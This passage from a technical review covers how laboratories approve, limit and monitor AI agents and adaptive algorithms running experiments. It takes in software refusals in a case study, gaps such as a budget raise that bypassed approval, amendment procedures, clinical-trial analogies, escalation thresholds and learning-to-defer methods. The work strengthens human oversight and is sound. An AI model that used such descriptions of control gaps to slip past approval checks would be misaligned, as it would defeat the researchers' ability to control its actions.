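2. The database service confirmed that the sample existed and belonged to a project the researcher could use.
3. Software on the instrument's own computer checked that the instrument was free, that the method was on its approved list and that the queue had space.
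4. After submission, the software checked whether the run had actually started.

The agent could not reach the instrument by any other route. When a request was refused, the agent received an error message with the reason, and its instructions were to correct the request.

The software refused or deferred 12 of the agent's 465 tool calls.

| Reason | Requests |
|---|---|
| The agent repeated an identical request | 3 |
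| The sample was already in the queue | 3 |
| The campaign already existed | 2 |
| Another session was using the instrument | 2 |
| The researcher had not yet enabled the agent | 1 |
| The instrument's queue of 20 runs was full | 1 |

All 12 refusals came in the first 52 minutes. The software had nothing to refuse during the 8 hours and 27 minutes when the researcher sent no messages. The agent never requested a forbidden well or an unapproved method, or tried to exceed its budget, so none of the refusals tested those limits. The campaign therefore shows that the software can block duplicate and conflicting requests, but provides little evidence about whether the software would enforce the approved limits. A laboratory can test that beforehand by submitting one request outside each limit and confirming that the software refuses it. Zhang and colleagues propose generating such tests automatically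 from each device's description.

The agent got usable data from 26 of the 28 samples and correctly flagged two samples as failed transfers. It identified potassium permanganate at the highest strength as the best condition, and an independent analysis of the same data confirmed this.

The weaknesses were mostly in the controls around the agent. The interface couldn't amend an approved campaign, so raising the limit from 20 injections to 30 bypassed the approval procedure. The increase proved unnecessary because the campaign used exactly 20. The researcher later asked to rerun the two failed samples, but the software blocked one because someone was operating the instrument directly, and the log records no further attempt at the other.

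The limit also left out 12 of the 32 injections. The agent made 11 of them as single injections before the approval, and the team ran the other, a solvent blank, while developing the method. A limit meant to protect an instrument or a scarce solvent has to count every run, including those made outside the approved campaign.

Nobody used the emergency stop during the campaign. It is designed to block new submissions and keep the agent from resuming until a person releases the stop, while any injection already under way finishes. A researcher could test it with a solvent blank before leaving the agent alone overnight.

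### The budget also steers the search

Since the researcher had asked for all 28 samples to be measured, the campaign could not show how well the agent chooses samples when it can't measure them all. Liu and colleagues therefore replaced the instrument with a simulator that returned the archived measurement of whichever sample the agent picked. They ran 23 simulated campaigns with budgets from 1 to 28 injections.

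With one or two injections, the agent never found the best sample. With four, it found it in two of three campaigns, and with eight or more it always did. It typically reached the best sample at about its seventh injection, compared with an average of 14.5 for a random order. The team did not compare the agent with Bayesian optimization or a simple fixed schedule, either of which might have done as well.

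When the budget covered all 28 wells, the agent worked through the plate in sequence and reached the best sample at its 21st injection. That sample is the 20th on the plate, reading row by row, so the agent was hardly searching. At 15 minutes per injection, it found that sample about three and a half hours later than it typically did on a tight budget. The agent had instructions to minimize injections, but the generous budget seems to have had more effect.

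Liu and colleagues caution that they ran the 28-injection budget only once and that more runs are needed to confirm the pattern. They also tested only one language model on one plate. Still, they sensibly advise that the expert choose the budget deliberately and that the objective state whether the aim is to find the best condition quickly or to map the whole plate. Extra effort did not help much in Kim's study either. Among the 12 agents that stated how many structures they had screened, the rank correlation between that number and how many of the ten best materials they reported was 0.10.

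The budget also affects how some conventional algorithms run. Li and Scarlett's schedule of growing batches starts with 15 experiments if the budget is 200 and with 18 if it is 300, so changing the budget halfway through would leave the early batches the wrong size. Expected improvement does not use the budget, so a larger one only makes the campaign run longer.

A reviewer can also release the budget in parts. In the running example, 50 experiments approved at 08:00 on Monday would last until 09:00 on Tuesday. The reviewer could look at the results after arriving on Tuesday and release the rest before the instrument stopped.

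### Other ways to enforce limits

Checking requests one at a time can miss problems in the plan as a whole. *Talk Freely, Execute Strictly* (Strickland, Vijeta and colleagues, 2026) proposes that software validate an entire workflow before any step runs. In the paper's example, one step loads a dataset and the next trains a model on certain columns of it. Each request can be valid on its own even if the dataset lacks those columns. Similarly, each of the 200 experiments in the running example may use its permitted 5 millilitres of stock, but together they need a litre and the bottle holds only 800 millilitres.

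Under this design, a language model can discuss anything with the researcher, but only a complete, valid request can run, and the person approves that same request. The main drawback is that the system can run only operations that someone has already registered, which is a problem for new methods. Strickland and colleagues also note that a valid request can still be scientifically inappropriate. They were still developing a test version, so nobody knows how often the checks would block useful work.

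An experiment can exceed safe limits on the way to final settings that are within them. *Safe-SDL* therefore has software reserve the equipment, simulate the whole operation and check the simulated path against the limits before anything moves. In its example, an AI planner proposes adding a catalyst all at once. The simulation predicts a temperature spike to 300 °C, the software rejects the plan, and the planner changes it to add the catalyst over 30 minutes. This works only if the simulation is accurate, and for unfamiliar reactions the framework uses conservative assumptions and narrower limits. *Safe-SDL* also has a controller adjust unsafe commands as little as possible during a run. The surrogate model then has to learn from the adjusted conditions, not the ones the program requested.

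Zhang and colleagues put some limits in a description of each device. Their example for a heater allows 4 to 150 °C, and the software would reject any request outside that range or in the wrong units. But the example sets a minimum hold time and no maximum, so a request to hold 150 °C for a month would pass the range check. Device limits are also wider than most campaigns need, so the campaign's own limits of 40 to 120 °C should apply as well. The team has built the software that controls devices and records commands, but the device descriptions and most of the safety checks are still proposals.

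Software also can't check whether the bottles are in their recorded positions. A request for vial 7 may be within every limit even if someone has put the wrong chemical there. In Möller and colleagues' flow-chemistry system, a technician at the machine has to log in and certify the vial layout before any chemistry can begin. The software beside the robot accepts only one active campaign at a time, so two sets of limits can't apply to the same equipment.

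### Amending an approved campaign

A campaign's limits may need to change after approval. In the ethanol-and-detergent search, the agent reduced the droplet's angle from 71.4° to 67.8°, close to the target of 65°. It then concluded that the available ingredients probably could not reach the target and recommended changing the formulation. An agent should be able to propose such a change, but a person should decide whether to accept it.

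The Toronto interface could have handled the researcher's change by showing the approval card again with the new budget marked. The card for an amendment should show:

- the old and new value of each item that changes
- who asked for the change, and why
- the results so far and how much of the budget is left
- the queued experiments that the new limits would forbid

Before anyone signs, the software should recheck all the limits, as Strickland and colleagues' design does whenever a user changes a parameter. In the running example, raising the budget from 200 experiments to 300 also raises the stock solution needed from 1 litre to 1.5 and moves the end of the campaign from Friday noon to Sunday at 14:00, when nobody is there to refill a bottle.

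The campaign can continue under the old limits while a request to loosen them waits. A request to tighten them for safety should take effect at once, and the software should recheck the approved queue against the new limits. The right person to sign depends on the change. *Safe-SDL* makes scientists responsible for the purpose of the research, and safety engineers and compliance officers for its safety limits. One way to apply that division is:

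| Change | Who signs | What else has to happen |
|---|---|---|
| Narrower range or smaller budget | Any researcher on the project | Recheck the queue |
| Larger budget | The original reviewer | Check supplies and the new end date |
| New material or wider range | The original reviewer and a safety officer | Assess the hazards again |
| New measure or method | The original reviewer | Recalculate earlier results, or keep them separate |
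| New objective | The original reviewer | Start a new campaign |

Every amendment needs a version number, and each experiment's record should include the version under which it ran. Kim's study is a good model. Before the launch, Kim sealed the charter, budgets and scoring rules by publishing a hash, a short code computed from a file. If anyone edits the file, its code no longer matches the published one. Kim then logged five numbered amendments on matters such as audit procedures, spending and conduct near the deadline. None changed the scientific task or the simulation method. One agent was already running when the first three took effect, so it received them by notice. A campaign program likewise has to load the new version before it proposes another experiment.

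Software could avoid the wait by widening its own limits as it gathers evidence, but *Safe-SDL* lists this as an open research problem. For now, the paper suggests giving a system more autonomy only after a long record without incidents, typically hundreds of operations, and reducing that autonomy automatically after a safety incident or a violation of the limits.

An amendment procedure is of little use if people can still edit the record directly. Only the approval software should be able to change the limits, and the log should show any other edit. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that, although their application can only add entries to the current log, someone with privileged access to the database could alter them. Researchers will also sometimes have to bypass the procedure at night to save a campaign. Zhang and colleagues' proposed event record includes a field for operator overrides.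 A laboratory could require a name and a reason in that field, then have the original reviewer examine the change the next morning.

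## Approving the rule that chooses the experiments

A reviewer who also wants to approve how the program chooses among the allowed experiments has to read its selection rule, which is different from reading a list of recipes.

### A policy and its reachable set

Statisticians call such a rule a policy. *Deep Adaptive Design* (2021), which introduced a way to train policies in simulation, defines one as a function from all previous experiments and their results to the next experiment. If x₁ is the first experiment and y₁ its result, the history after t experiments is

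h_t = (x₁, y₁), …, (x_t, y_t)

and the policy π supplies the next experiment, x_{t+1} = π(h_t). In the running example, π fits the surrogate model to the history and returns the candidate with the highest expected improvement. A fixed list is also a policy, one that ignores the results. *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design* (2023) points out that nothing is lost by writing a policy this way, because for a given model the history holds everything relevant to the choice. The function can also involve chance. *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026) uses policies that assign a probability to each possible experiment.

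Someone who approves a rule instead of a list of experiments knows how the program will choose but not which experiments will run. They therefore need to know the rule's reachable set, which is every experiment it could choose under any possible results.

The dye plate that Liu and colleagues measured has 28 samples. Suppose an agent may make up to eight injections and never repeat a sample. It has 28 choices for the first injection, 27 for the second, and so on down to 21 for the eighth, which makes about 125 billion possible orders. Reading them all at one second each would take almost 4,000 years. But the agent can choose from only 28 samples, and a reviewer can check those in 2 hours and 20 minutes at five minutes each. The reviewer can also check the limits that apply to every order: at most eight injections, one locked method, and two hours of instrument time at 15 minutes per injection.

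Some rules allow far fewer possible orders of injection. The plate holds each of its six oxidants at four strengths, so a chemist could write, "Inject all six oxidants at the highest strength, then inject the winner at the next two strengths down." That rule also uses eight injections.

| What the reviewer signs | Experiments it can reach | Possible orders |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed list of eight samples | 8 | 1 |
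| Six oxidants at the highest strength, then the winner at the next two | 18 | 6 |
| Any eight different samples, as the agent chooses | 28 | About 125 billion |

The reviewer can read all six orders of the second rule in a few minutes. For the third rule, they can check only the members and the totals.

The reactor in the running example has infinitely many reachable experiments, because temperature and time vary continuously. With only two settings, a reviewer can still check the allowed region by examining its edges, provided the hazard grows steadily toward them. The reviewer doesn't need to work out which allowed experiments the rule would choose, because if all of them are acceptable, so are the ones it chooses, at least when considered one at a time.

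### When every member is safe but the whole is not

The order of experiments can affect their results. In the dye campaign, the two weakest oxidants gave about 1% or less of the best sample's product signal. If the instrument carried 1% of each sample over into the next, a weak sample injected right after the best one could appear to contain twice as much product as it did, even though nothing was wrong with either sample. Software could check all 756 ordered pairs, or the rule could require a solvent blank after any strong signal, which takes another run. Checking pairs would miss deposits that build up over dozens of injections.

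Experiments that are harmless individually can also cause damage together, and adaptive rules make this more likely because they return to promising conditions. Suppose the reactor's seals tolerate 30 hours above 110 °C and each run lasts half an hour. If the best yields lie near 115 °C, the program might spend 100 of its 200 experiments there, which is 50 hours. The reviewer should assume the worst case, in which all 200 runs exceed 110 °C, and limit such runs to 60.

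Neither check helps much when an agent can invent new steps, as half of Kim's agents did with crystal structures. If an agent writes its own robot protocols, reviewers have no list of possible actions to inspect. The laboratory can restrict the agent to registered operations with fixed ranges, so that reviewers can again describe what it could do, or it can require separate approval for each new operation. Without one of these limits, a reviewer is approving the agent itself rather than a rule for choosing experiments.

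### Rules approved in advance in clinical trials

Medicine has the most developed practice of approving a rule before anyone knows the results. An adaptive clinical trial can change course in response to its own data, but only in ways its planners specified beforehand. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gives its final guidance in *Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials of Drugs and Biologics* (2019). In 2025 it also published *E20 Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials*, a draft marked "not for implementation" from the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), through which drug regulators agree on common guidelines. ICH finalized a different guideline at its June 2026 assembly, according to Swissmedic's *Meeting of the International Council for Harmonisation*.

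Under both texts, planners should state in advance the number and timing of interim analyses, what may change, the statistical methods and the decision rule. The FDA describes one example, PARADIGM-HF, a heart-failure trial that compared a new drug combination with an established drug, counting deaths from cardiovascular causes and hospital stays for heart failure. The planners scheduled interim analyses after one-third, one-half and two-thirds of the expected events, and set a boundary at each for stopping if the new treatment was clearly better. The trial stopped after the third analysis. Its rule for success had only four possible endings, so a regulator could examine every one.

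The planners set those boundaries to keep false positives rare. A conventional trial has a 2.5% chance of declaring a useless drug effective. If the statisticians test at the 2.5% level both halfway through and at the end, the chance rises to about 4%. E20 warns that the false-positive rate can more than double when planners adjust the number of patients to fit the interim result and then analyse the data as if nothing had changed.

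An independent data monitoring committee reads the interim results. The company and the doctors generally do not see them, because the results might change which patients they enrol or how they treat them. The committee can recommend stopping, and the company then decides. The committee may also depart from the planned rule if the plan allows it. In E20's example, the rule picks the more effective of two doses, but the higher dose turns out to have an unexpected safety problem. Planners can instead make a rule binding, so that the company must follow it. If a trial meets a binding rule for stopping because the drug seems not to work, but continues anyway, the FDA will probably treat the trial as a failure whatever the final result.

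Approving a rule takes work. *EU pharmaceutical groups suggest fixes to ICH E20 guideline* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that drug companies and industry groups complained to the European regulator that justifying an adaptive trial appears to take more effort than justifying an ordinary one. Laboratories can usually ask for less justification. The E20 guideline lets exploratory trials describe general principles for adapting instead of an exact rule, because later trials normally confirm the findings. A search for a reaction recipe is closer to an exploratory trial, as long as somebody retests the best recipe.

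### Testing a rule before signing it

A laboratory can test a rule by connecting it to a simulator that returns results in place of the instrument. Archived data can supply those results only if they include every experiment the rule could choose, as they do for the dye plate. Otherwise the laboratory can fit a model to old experiments, as Wen and colleagues did for conductive coatings, or invent yield surfaces. With an invented surface, the chemist knows the right answer and can introduce faults on purpose.

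For the reactor, a useful set of tests might be:

| Simulated laboratory | What to look for |
|---|---|
| Yields from a model fitted to old data | Best yield found, compared with a fixed list of 200 experiments |
| The same yield everywhere, plus noise | How often the program reports a winner or stops early |
| Best yield at the hottest allowed settings | Total hours above 110 °C |
| Yields that fall slowly as the stock solution ages | Whether the program blames the settings |
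| Every measurement fails after run 50 | Whether the campaign stops after five failures |

The example of the ageing stock is based on a problem in clinical trials. Some trials assign more patients to whichever treatment is doing better, much as a search program does with experiments. E20 warns that this can produce false positives if the patients change over time. Similarly, if a reactor campaign moved from short runs to long ones while the stock weakened, the long runs would look worse than they are. Repeating one reference recipe about every 20 runs would reveal the decline.

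Stopping rules need a separate test, because a program that stops at the first high reading tends to stop on one raised by measurement error. Suppose the best recipe truly yields 86%, measurements have a standard deviation of 2 points, and the program stops at the first reading of 90% or more. Each run of that recipe has about a 2.3% chance of reaching 90%. Over 50 runs, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9772⁵⁰, or 68%. If the rule also requires a repeat run to reach 90%, the chance of stopping falls to about 3%.

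Estimating small error rates takes many simulated campaigns. E20 suggests that planners may need 100,000 or more repetitions per scenario for the false-positive rate. If the true rate is 2.5%, the standard error is 0.05 percentage points with 100,000 repetitions and 0.5 points with 1,000. An ordinary computer can run that many campaigns for a conventional algorithm in a small search space, but refitting a Gaussian process 200 times in each campaign adds a lot of computing time, and few chemists need such precision. Other items on the E20 list take little effort. The planners should include a well-understood design, such as a non-adaptive one, look at the spread of outcomes as well as the average, record the random seed, and describe a few individual simulated trials that unfolded differently. Laboratory reviewers may learn more from reading three simulated campaigns from start to finish than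 from any average.

### What adapting is worth

If a fixed list of experiments would do nearly as well as the rule, the reviewer should approve the list instead. How much better the rule does depends on whether early results change which experiments are worth running later.

Sometimes the best later experiments are the same whatever the earlier results, so a list drawn up in advance does exactly as well as a policy that adapts. *Sequential Bayesian optimal experimental design via approximate dynamic programming* (2016) works through an example with a linear model and normally distributed noise. The same is true of mapping a whole yield surface with a Gaussian process whose settings stay fixed, because its uncertainty doesn't depend on the measured yields.

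Suppose a chemist wants to find the temperature, somewhere between 40 and 120 °C, at which a product starts to decompose, and each run shows only whether it did. Seven evenly spaced runs, listed in advance, narrow the answer to a 10 °C range. If each run instead tests the midpoint of the remaining range, seven runs narrow it to about 0.6 °C. A fixed list would need 127 runs to match that.

Trials gain less. The FDA calculates that one interim analysis halfway through, with a common and demanding boundary for early success, reduces the expected number of patients by roughly 15% if the drug works as well as the planners hoped. The trial then has about a 30% chance of stopping at the halfway point, which halves the number of patients. If the drug doesn't work, that boundary barely reduces the expected number.

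In three replays of the dye plate, the agent found the best sample every time with eight injections. Eight samples picked at random would include it only 29% of the time, but random choice is easy to beat. A chemist who had listed all six oxidants at the highest strength would have measured the best sample within six injections, without adapting. That list has the benefit of hindsight, though. Too much oxidant can turn the starting material into other products. If that had happened here, the list would have missed the best strength, while the two-step rule would have gone on to try weaker mixtures.

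### Rules that nobody can read

Expected improvement considers only the next experiment. *Deep Adaptive Design* notes that choosing one step at a time is not the best overall policy, since an experiment that looks unremarkable now may allow better choices later. Some researchers therefore train neural networks to plan the whole campaign, and others let language-model agents choose. A reviewer can recompute that one experiment has an expected improvement of 2.4 and another 2.2, but cannot predict a network's choices by reading its weights. On this view, a regulator would not recognise signing such a policy as approving a rule.

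Limiting which experiments the agent can choose solves part of this problem. An agent limited to eight injections of 28 checked samples can waste at most two hours of instrument time, however strange its reasoning. This protection is much weaker when a campaign's experiments are safe but expensive, because an unreadable policy could spend the entire budget badly without breaking a limit.

Freezing the policy also helps, because the reviewer then knows that the tested version is the one that will run. *Step-DAD* (2025) describes earlier methods that train a policy once, before the experiment, and then leave it unchanged. Its own method keeps training the policy as data arrive, so a reviewer would have to approve the training procedure as well as the starting version. For a language-model agent, freezing has to cover the model version, the instructions and the tools. The Toronto agent could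 also search the literature and the web, so its next choice could depend on a page edited that morning. A laboratory could switch off searching during the campaign or give the agent saved copies of its sources.

Replay tests then show how the frozen policy behaves, but they need more repetitions than they usually get. Three successes in three replays are compatible with a true success rate as low as 37%, at 95% confidence. To show with the same confidence that the policy fails less than 5% of the time, a laboratory would need 59 replays without a failure. Running that many is difficult with language models. The Toronto team cut its replays to one each at budgets of 20 and 28 injections because long campaigns required so many agent calls. The replays should also use the budget the reviewer is about to approve, since the Toronto agent searched differently when its budget allowed it to measure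 everything.

The objection also asks for more than medicine does. A monitoring committee is not a readable rule either, and nobody can predict what its members will conclude from an unexpected side effect. Statisticians get around this with tests that remain valid whatever the committee picks from the planned options. One such test combines the results from patients enrolled before and after the interim analysis as

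z = √w · z₁ + √(1 − w) · z₂

where z₁ and z₂ are the standardized results of the two groups and w is a weight that the planners fix before the trial starts. If the drug does nothing, z₂ follows the same distribution however many patients the committee adds, so the false-positive rate stays at 2.5%.

A laboratory can get similar protection by making the final measurement independent of the search. Once the agent has chosen its best recipe, someone runs it several times from fresh stock, alongside the previous best, and reports only those results. An agent with a poor strategy may still miss a better recipe, but a lucky reading during its search can no longer inflate the reported yield.

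## Sending only costly, unusual or flagged experiments to a person

A laboratory that has approved a campaign's limits, or the rule that chooses its experiments, can still have a person look at the few experiments most likely to go wrong. Software teams do something similar when they pre-authorize routine kinds of change. In the running example, the procedure could be:

1. The program proposes an experiment, and software rejects it if it breaks a hard limit.
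2. For the rest, software estimates the chance of a fault and the loss it would cause.
3. Low scorers join the approved queue at once.
4. High scorers go to the reviewer, along with the reason for the escalation. Meanwhile the program treats them as pending and runs routine experiments.
5. Software also picks some low scorers at random for the reviewer to check.

A fault here means anything that would have made a well-informed reviewer stop the experiment, such as a wrong concentration or a step that could crack the reactor.

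### When a review pays for itself

Let p be the chance that a proposal has a fault, L the loss if the faulty experiment runs, d the chance that the reviewer catches the fault, and C the cost of review and delay. Without a review, the expected loss is p·L. With one, the laboratory pays C and still loses p·(1 − d)·L on average, because the reviewer misses some faults. The review is worth it when

p·d·L > C, or p > C / (d·L)

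Suppose a faulty run would cost $2,000 and the reviewer catches 60% of faults. If the reviewer's time and the instrument's time each cost $60 an hour, 10 minutes of reading and 15 minutes of idle instrument time cost $25. Review then saves money on average when the probability of a fault is above 25 / (0.6 × 2,000), or about 2.1%.

| Reviewer catches | Threshold, $2,000 loss | Threshold, $20,000 loss |
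|---|---|---|
| 90% of faults | 1.4% | 0.14% |
| 60% | 2.1% | 0.21% |
| 30% | 4.2% | 0.42% |
| 10% | 12.5% | 1.25% |

According to the formula, a reviewer who misses a lot should get fewer proposals, because each review by that person prevents less. To make up for the misses, the laboratory would do better to tighten its hard limits or find another reviewer.

Selective review can save money when full review doesn't. Suppose 20 of a campaign's 200 experiments each have a 6% chance of a $2,000 fault, and the other 180 each have a 0.5% chance. If a review costs $25 and catches 60% of faults, reviewing all 200 costs $5,000 and prevents an average of $2,520 in losses. Reviewing only the 20 riskier experiments costs $500 and prevents an average of $1,440.

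The cost of delay depends on what the instrument does in the meantime. If it stands idle for the whole 14-hour night, escalating a proposal costs $850 and the threshold rises to 71%, so almost nothing would be worth escalating. If it runs routine experiments instead, the only cost is the $10 of reading, and the threshold drops to 0.8%. Reviewers also reject some sound proposals. If they reject 5% of them, and each lost experiment was worth $100, the threshold in the main example rises from 2.1% to about 2.5%.

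The hardest number to get is p, though past campaigns can supply a rough average. The Ginkgo team found fundamental design flaws in two of 480 plates, or 0.4%. At that rate, a five-minute check that held up no instrument would have saved money only if a wasted plate cost more than about $2,000. The formula is unsuitable for experiments where a fault could injure someone. Those should go to a person whatever the estimated chance, or a hard limit should rule them out.

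### What triggers an escalation

Software can compute most triggers from the proposal, the stock records and the surrogate model.

| Trigger | How software computes it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Price | Instrument time and materials at replacement cost | 30 minutes and 5 ml of stock: about $30 |
| Scarce sample | Amount requested divided by amount left | 2 mg of the last 5 mg: 40% |
| Hazard class | Worst hazard code among the ingredients, plus a check of each pair | An oxidizer with a flammable solvent |
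| Distance | Gap to the nearest past experiment, each range scaled to length 1 | 60 °C and 18 minutes: 0.24 from 70 °C and 14 minutes |
| Predictive variance | Chance that a predicted quantity passes a safe value | Pressure above the reactor's rating |
| Disagreement | Spread between the predictions of several models | Yields of 56%, 58% and 31% |
| Irreversibility | A label on each registered operation | Using up the last sample |

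#### Price, scarcity and irreversibility

The threshold formula gives three cost tiers. Suppose the chance of a fault, estimated from records, is between 0.5% and 5%, and the reviewer is the same as before. An experiment with less than about $830 at stake then never needs a person on cost grounds, and one with more than about $8,300 always does. Between those amounts, the other triggers determine whether a person reviews the experiment. National X-ray and neutron facilities are probably in the top tier, since Le Houx cites the cost of a failure at an experimental station as one reason full autonomy is an unacceptable risk there.

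Catalogue prices understate the value of some samples. An enzyme that took a month to purify may have no catalogue price, so the software should value it at the cost of making it again.

With *PUDA* (2026), a software layer between AI agents and laboratory instruments, an agent can handle irreversible steps by drafting a protocol, explaining what the hardware will do, and waiting for approval before it sends commands that move instruments, apply voltage, heat a reactor or consume samples. But every experiment in the running example heats a reactor and consumes stock, so a rule based on those categories alone would send every experiment to a person. The rule also needs thresholds, such as heating above 110 °C or using more than a fifth of the remaining stock.

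#### Hazard class

Chemical suppliers label products with codes from the Globally Harmonized System, an international scheme in which H302 means "harmful if swallowed" and H300 means "fatal if swallowed". *MolSafeEval* (2026), a test of the safety of AI-generated molecules, sorts 68 of these codes into five levels of severity. A laboratory could use a similar ranking and ask a person to review any experiment with an ingredient above a chosen level.

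Hazard codes for single ingredients miss dangerous combinations. Hypochlorite solution and dilute acid are both common on a lab bench, but together they release chlorine. *Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories* (2026) describes VERID, a system that holds a table of chemical compatibility and rejects hazardous combinations in a simulation before anything runs. A newly designed molecule may have no hazard codes, so toxicologists often estimate its hazards from similar substances. *O-QT Assistant* (2026) presents an AI assistant that automates part of that work for regulatory assessments.

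*LABSHIELD* (2026), a test of how AI models reason about laboratory safety, defines four hazard tiers, only one of which involves a person. The AI carries out harmless operations by itself, checks or corrects itself on low-risk ones, stops and alerts someone to a moderate hazard, and refuses high-risk tasks.

Chemists have also started to build agents for this job. Kang, Leong and colleagues posted a preprint on one, *El Agente Seguro*, in June 2026. Liu and colleagues say it could be added to their own system to assess hazards before a person approves a campaign's limits. They have not yet combined the two, and they list a tested trigger for human intervention as future work.

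A language model that flags hazards can miss some of them. *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Safety Risks in Scientific Labs* tested models on 765 multiple-choice questions and 404 realistic scenarios and found them far from reliable enough for safe laboratory work. Newer models may do better, but a laboratory should test its checker on known hazards before relying on it.

#### Unusual experiments

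Distance and variance are easy to compute but awkward as triggers for review, because Bayesian optimization favors uncertain experiments by design. The optimizer proposed 60 °C and 18 minutes partly because the predicted yield there was uncertain by 12 points. A trigger on yield variance would send the reviewer the most informative experiments and, early in a campaign, nearly every experiment.

Applying the variance to whatever could go wrong makes more sense. Suppose the reactor can take 10 bar and a second model predicts a pressure of 6 bar, with a standard deviation of 1.5 bar. If the error follows a normal distribution, the chance of exceeding 10 bar is 0.4%, and the experiment runs. If the standard deviation is 3 bar, the chance is 9%, and the proposal goes to a person. This probability is the p in the threshold formula.

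An experiment can also be close to past ones and still be a bad idea. The University of York's *York study warns AI synthesis tools could lock-in toxic solvent use* (2026) reports that AI tools trained on patent chemistry could entrench the field's reliance on hazardous solvents. A distance trigger would not flag such a solvent.

Checking for disagreement between models has a similar weakness, because models that learned from the same data tend to share its errors. In Kim's methane-storage study, 15 of the 16 agents agreed on the same faulty database entry, so comparing their answers would have given little sign of the error.

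Under Le Cong's rule, anything the protocol doesn't mention needs human approval. The software doesn't need a model to apply this rule, because it only has to check whether the protocol lists the action. Cong also told *Genetic Engineering & Biotechnology News* that people should judge the risks of actions such as editing a human gene. The rule works best with a detailed protocol. If the protocol says only "optimize the yield", an agent can treat almost any action as covered.

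#### A trigger for the whole campaign

Some problems show up only across many experiments. Dailing's *“AI advisor” helps self-driving labs share control* (2025) describes a program at Argonne National Laboratory that monitored a campaign on a self-driving laboratory called Polybot. When performance declined, the program prompted the researchers to decide whether to change the search strategy or narrow the range of designs. The campaign produced a polymer that conducts both ions and electrons and performed 150% better than polymers made by the previous leading technique. That comparison covers the whole method, so it doesn't show how much the prompts contributed. Such prompts take little of the researchers' time, since they might appear a few times in a campaign.

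### Learning which cases to hand over

The threshold formula uses one catch rate for all reviewers and all proposals. Computer scientists study a more flexible version called learning to defer, in which a program learns from past decisions which cases to decide itself and which to hand to a person. An older approach, which dates back to C. K. Chow in 1970, hands over a case whenever the model is unsure. Learning to defer also estimates how likely the person is to be right. For a case x, the program gives the decision to expert j if

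P(expert j is right | x) > P(model is right | x)

and no other expert has a better chance. The program therefore keeps a difficult case if the available people would probably do worse.

Applied literally, this rule would send every case to the best expert. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) presents a method called DeCCaF that avoids this. One model estimates the right answer, and a second estimates each expert's chance of getting it right. A solver then assigns a whole batch of cases to get as many correct decisions as possible without exceeding anyone's capacity. Training weights each mistake by its cost.

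The DeCCaF tests used synthetic applications for bank accounts, about 1.1% of them fraudulent. An alert model flagged suspicious applications, and DeCCaF divided them between a classifier and nine simulated fraud analysts, usually a tenth each. Across six combinations of alert rate and error cost, DeCCaF reduced the cost of errors by 8.4% on average. It clearly beat the main rival method in five of the six, and in the sixth it did no better than assigning cases at random.

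| Who decided the suspicious applications | Error cost per 100 cases |
|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 4.01 |
| Classifier and analysts, random assignment | 3.5 |
| Classifier and analysts, rival method | 3.55 |
| Classifier and analysts, DeCCaF | 3.19 |

These figures are for the scenario with more alerts and the middle cost ratio, with a missed fraud counted as 1. Most of the improvement over the classifier came from involving the analysts at all, and choosing carefully who got which case added somewhat less.

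Analysts also get tired. Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, developed a method called FALCON that counts how many cases a person has already decided in a session. In their model, accuracy first rises as the person warms up, then falls along an S-shaped curve:

w(ρ) = w_base + (w_peak − w_base) / (1 + exp[k(ρ − m)])

Here ρ is the number of cases decided so far, w_peak and w_base are the best and worst accuracy, m is the midpoint of the decline, and k sets how steep it is. With one of the team's parameter sets and a session of 100 cases, accuracy drops from 96% after 20 cases to 73% after 60. FALCON learns by trial and error when to send work to the person, up to a set share of the total.

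FALCON beat every rival on four collections of images. Averaged over all ways of splitting the work between person and model, it was right 74.0% of the time on photographs with 100 categories, compared with 71.0% for the best rival. It led by 0.9 to 1.5 percentage points on the other three collections, which included colon tissue slides. When the simulated reviewers hardly tired, splitting the work was no better than giving it all to one of them, the person or the model.

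Both methods' results come from simulated reviewers. Alves (2023), in *FiFAR*, likewise used 50 synthetic analysts for a public test set because real human decisions are expensive to collect. The FALCON team did use one measurement of real people, a 1997 study by Cowley and Gale. In that study, radiologists' recall on mammograms (the share of real cases they caught) fell from 78% to 66% over 100 consecutive readings. FALCON still came out ahead when the team simulated this decline, but no radiologist worked with it.

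A drop of that size would barely change which experiments a laboratory sends to a person. If the loss is $2,000 and a review costs $25, the threshold rises from 1.6% to 1.9%, a smaller change than the likely error in any estimate of p.

Few laboratories have enough data to train such a system. DeCCaF learned from about 2,900 decisions per analyst and did worse with fewer. A reviewer who approves 75 experiments a week would need nine months to make that many decisions. A laboratory with limited reviewing time can get much of the benefit by ranking the escalated proposals by p·d·L and having the reviewer start with the highest.

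### Checking what nobody flagged

The main weakness of escalation is that a person never sees faults the score misses. In the earlier example with 200 experiments, the 180 routine ones contain 0.9 faults on average, compared with 1.2 in the 20 that a person reviews. These estimates can leave out faults the laboratory hasn't allowed for. Neither distance nor price would have flagged the two mixtures that got false scores in the ethanol-and-detergent search. *Safe-SDL* warns that a failed sensor can corrupt the system's picture of the laboratory, and the triggers for human review rely on that same picture.

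The remedy is to have a person check a random sample of the unflagged experiments. Suppose a fraction q of them have faults and the reviewer catches a fault with probability d. The chance of checking n experiments and finding nothing is (1 − d·q)ⁿ. If that chance is below 5%, a clean sample rules out a fault rate as high as q with 95% confidence. That requires

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − d·q), or roughly 3 / (d·q)

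| Fault rate to rule out | Clean checks needed, reviewer catches everything | Clean checks needed, reviewer catches 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 99 |
| 2% | 149 | 249 |
| 1% | 299 | 498 |
| 0.5% | 598 | 998 |

An instrument that runs all week completes 336 half-hour experiments. Checking a tenth of them, at ten minutes each, takes between five and six hours of reading a week. If every check is clean, the laboratory reaches 249 in a little over seven weeks. It would then know that fewer than about 2% of its unflagged experiments have faults, which is close to the threshold in the main example.

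Triggers can miss most faults even when the fault rate in unflagged experiments is low. Suppose a laboratory's reviewers catch every fault in the experiments they check, and they find 12 in 200 flagged experiments and none in 299 of the 1,800 unflagged ones. As many as 16 faults could still remain among the 1,800, so the triggers might be missing 57% of all faults. To show that the triggers miss no more than a fifth, the laboratory would have to check about 950 of the 1,800 and find no faults. Few laboratories will check that many, so most should report the fault rate in unflagged work and avoid claiming that their triggers catch nearly everything.

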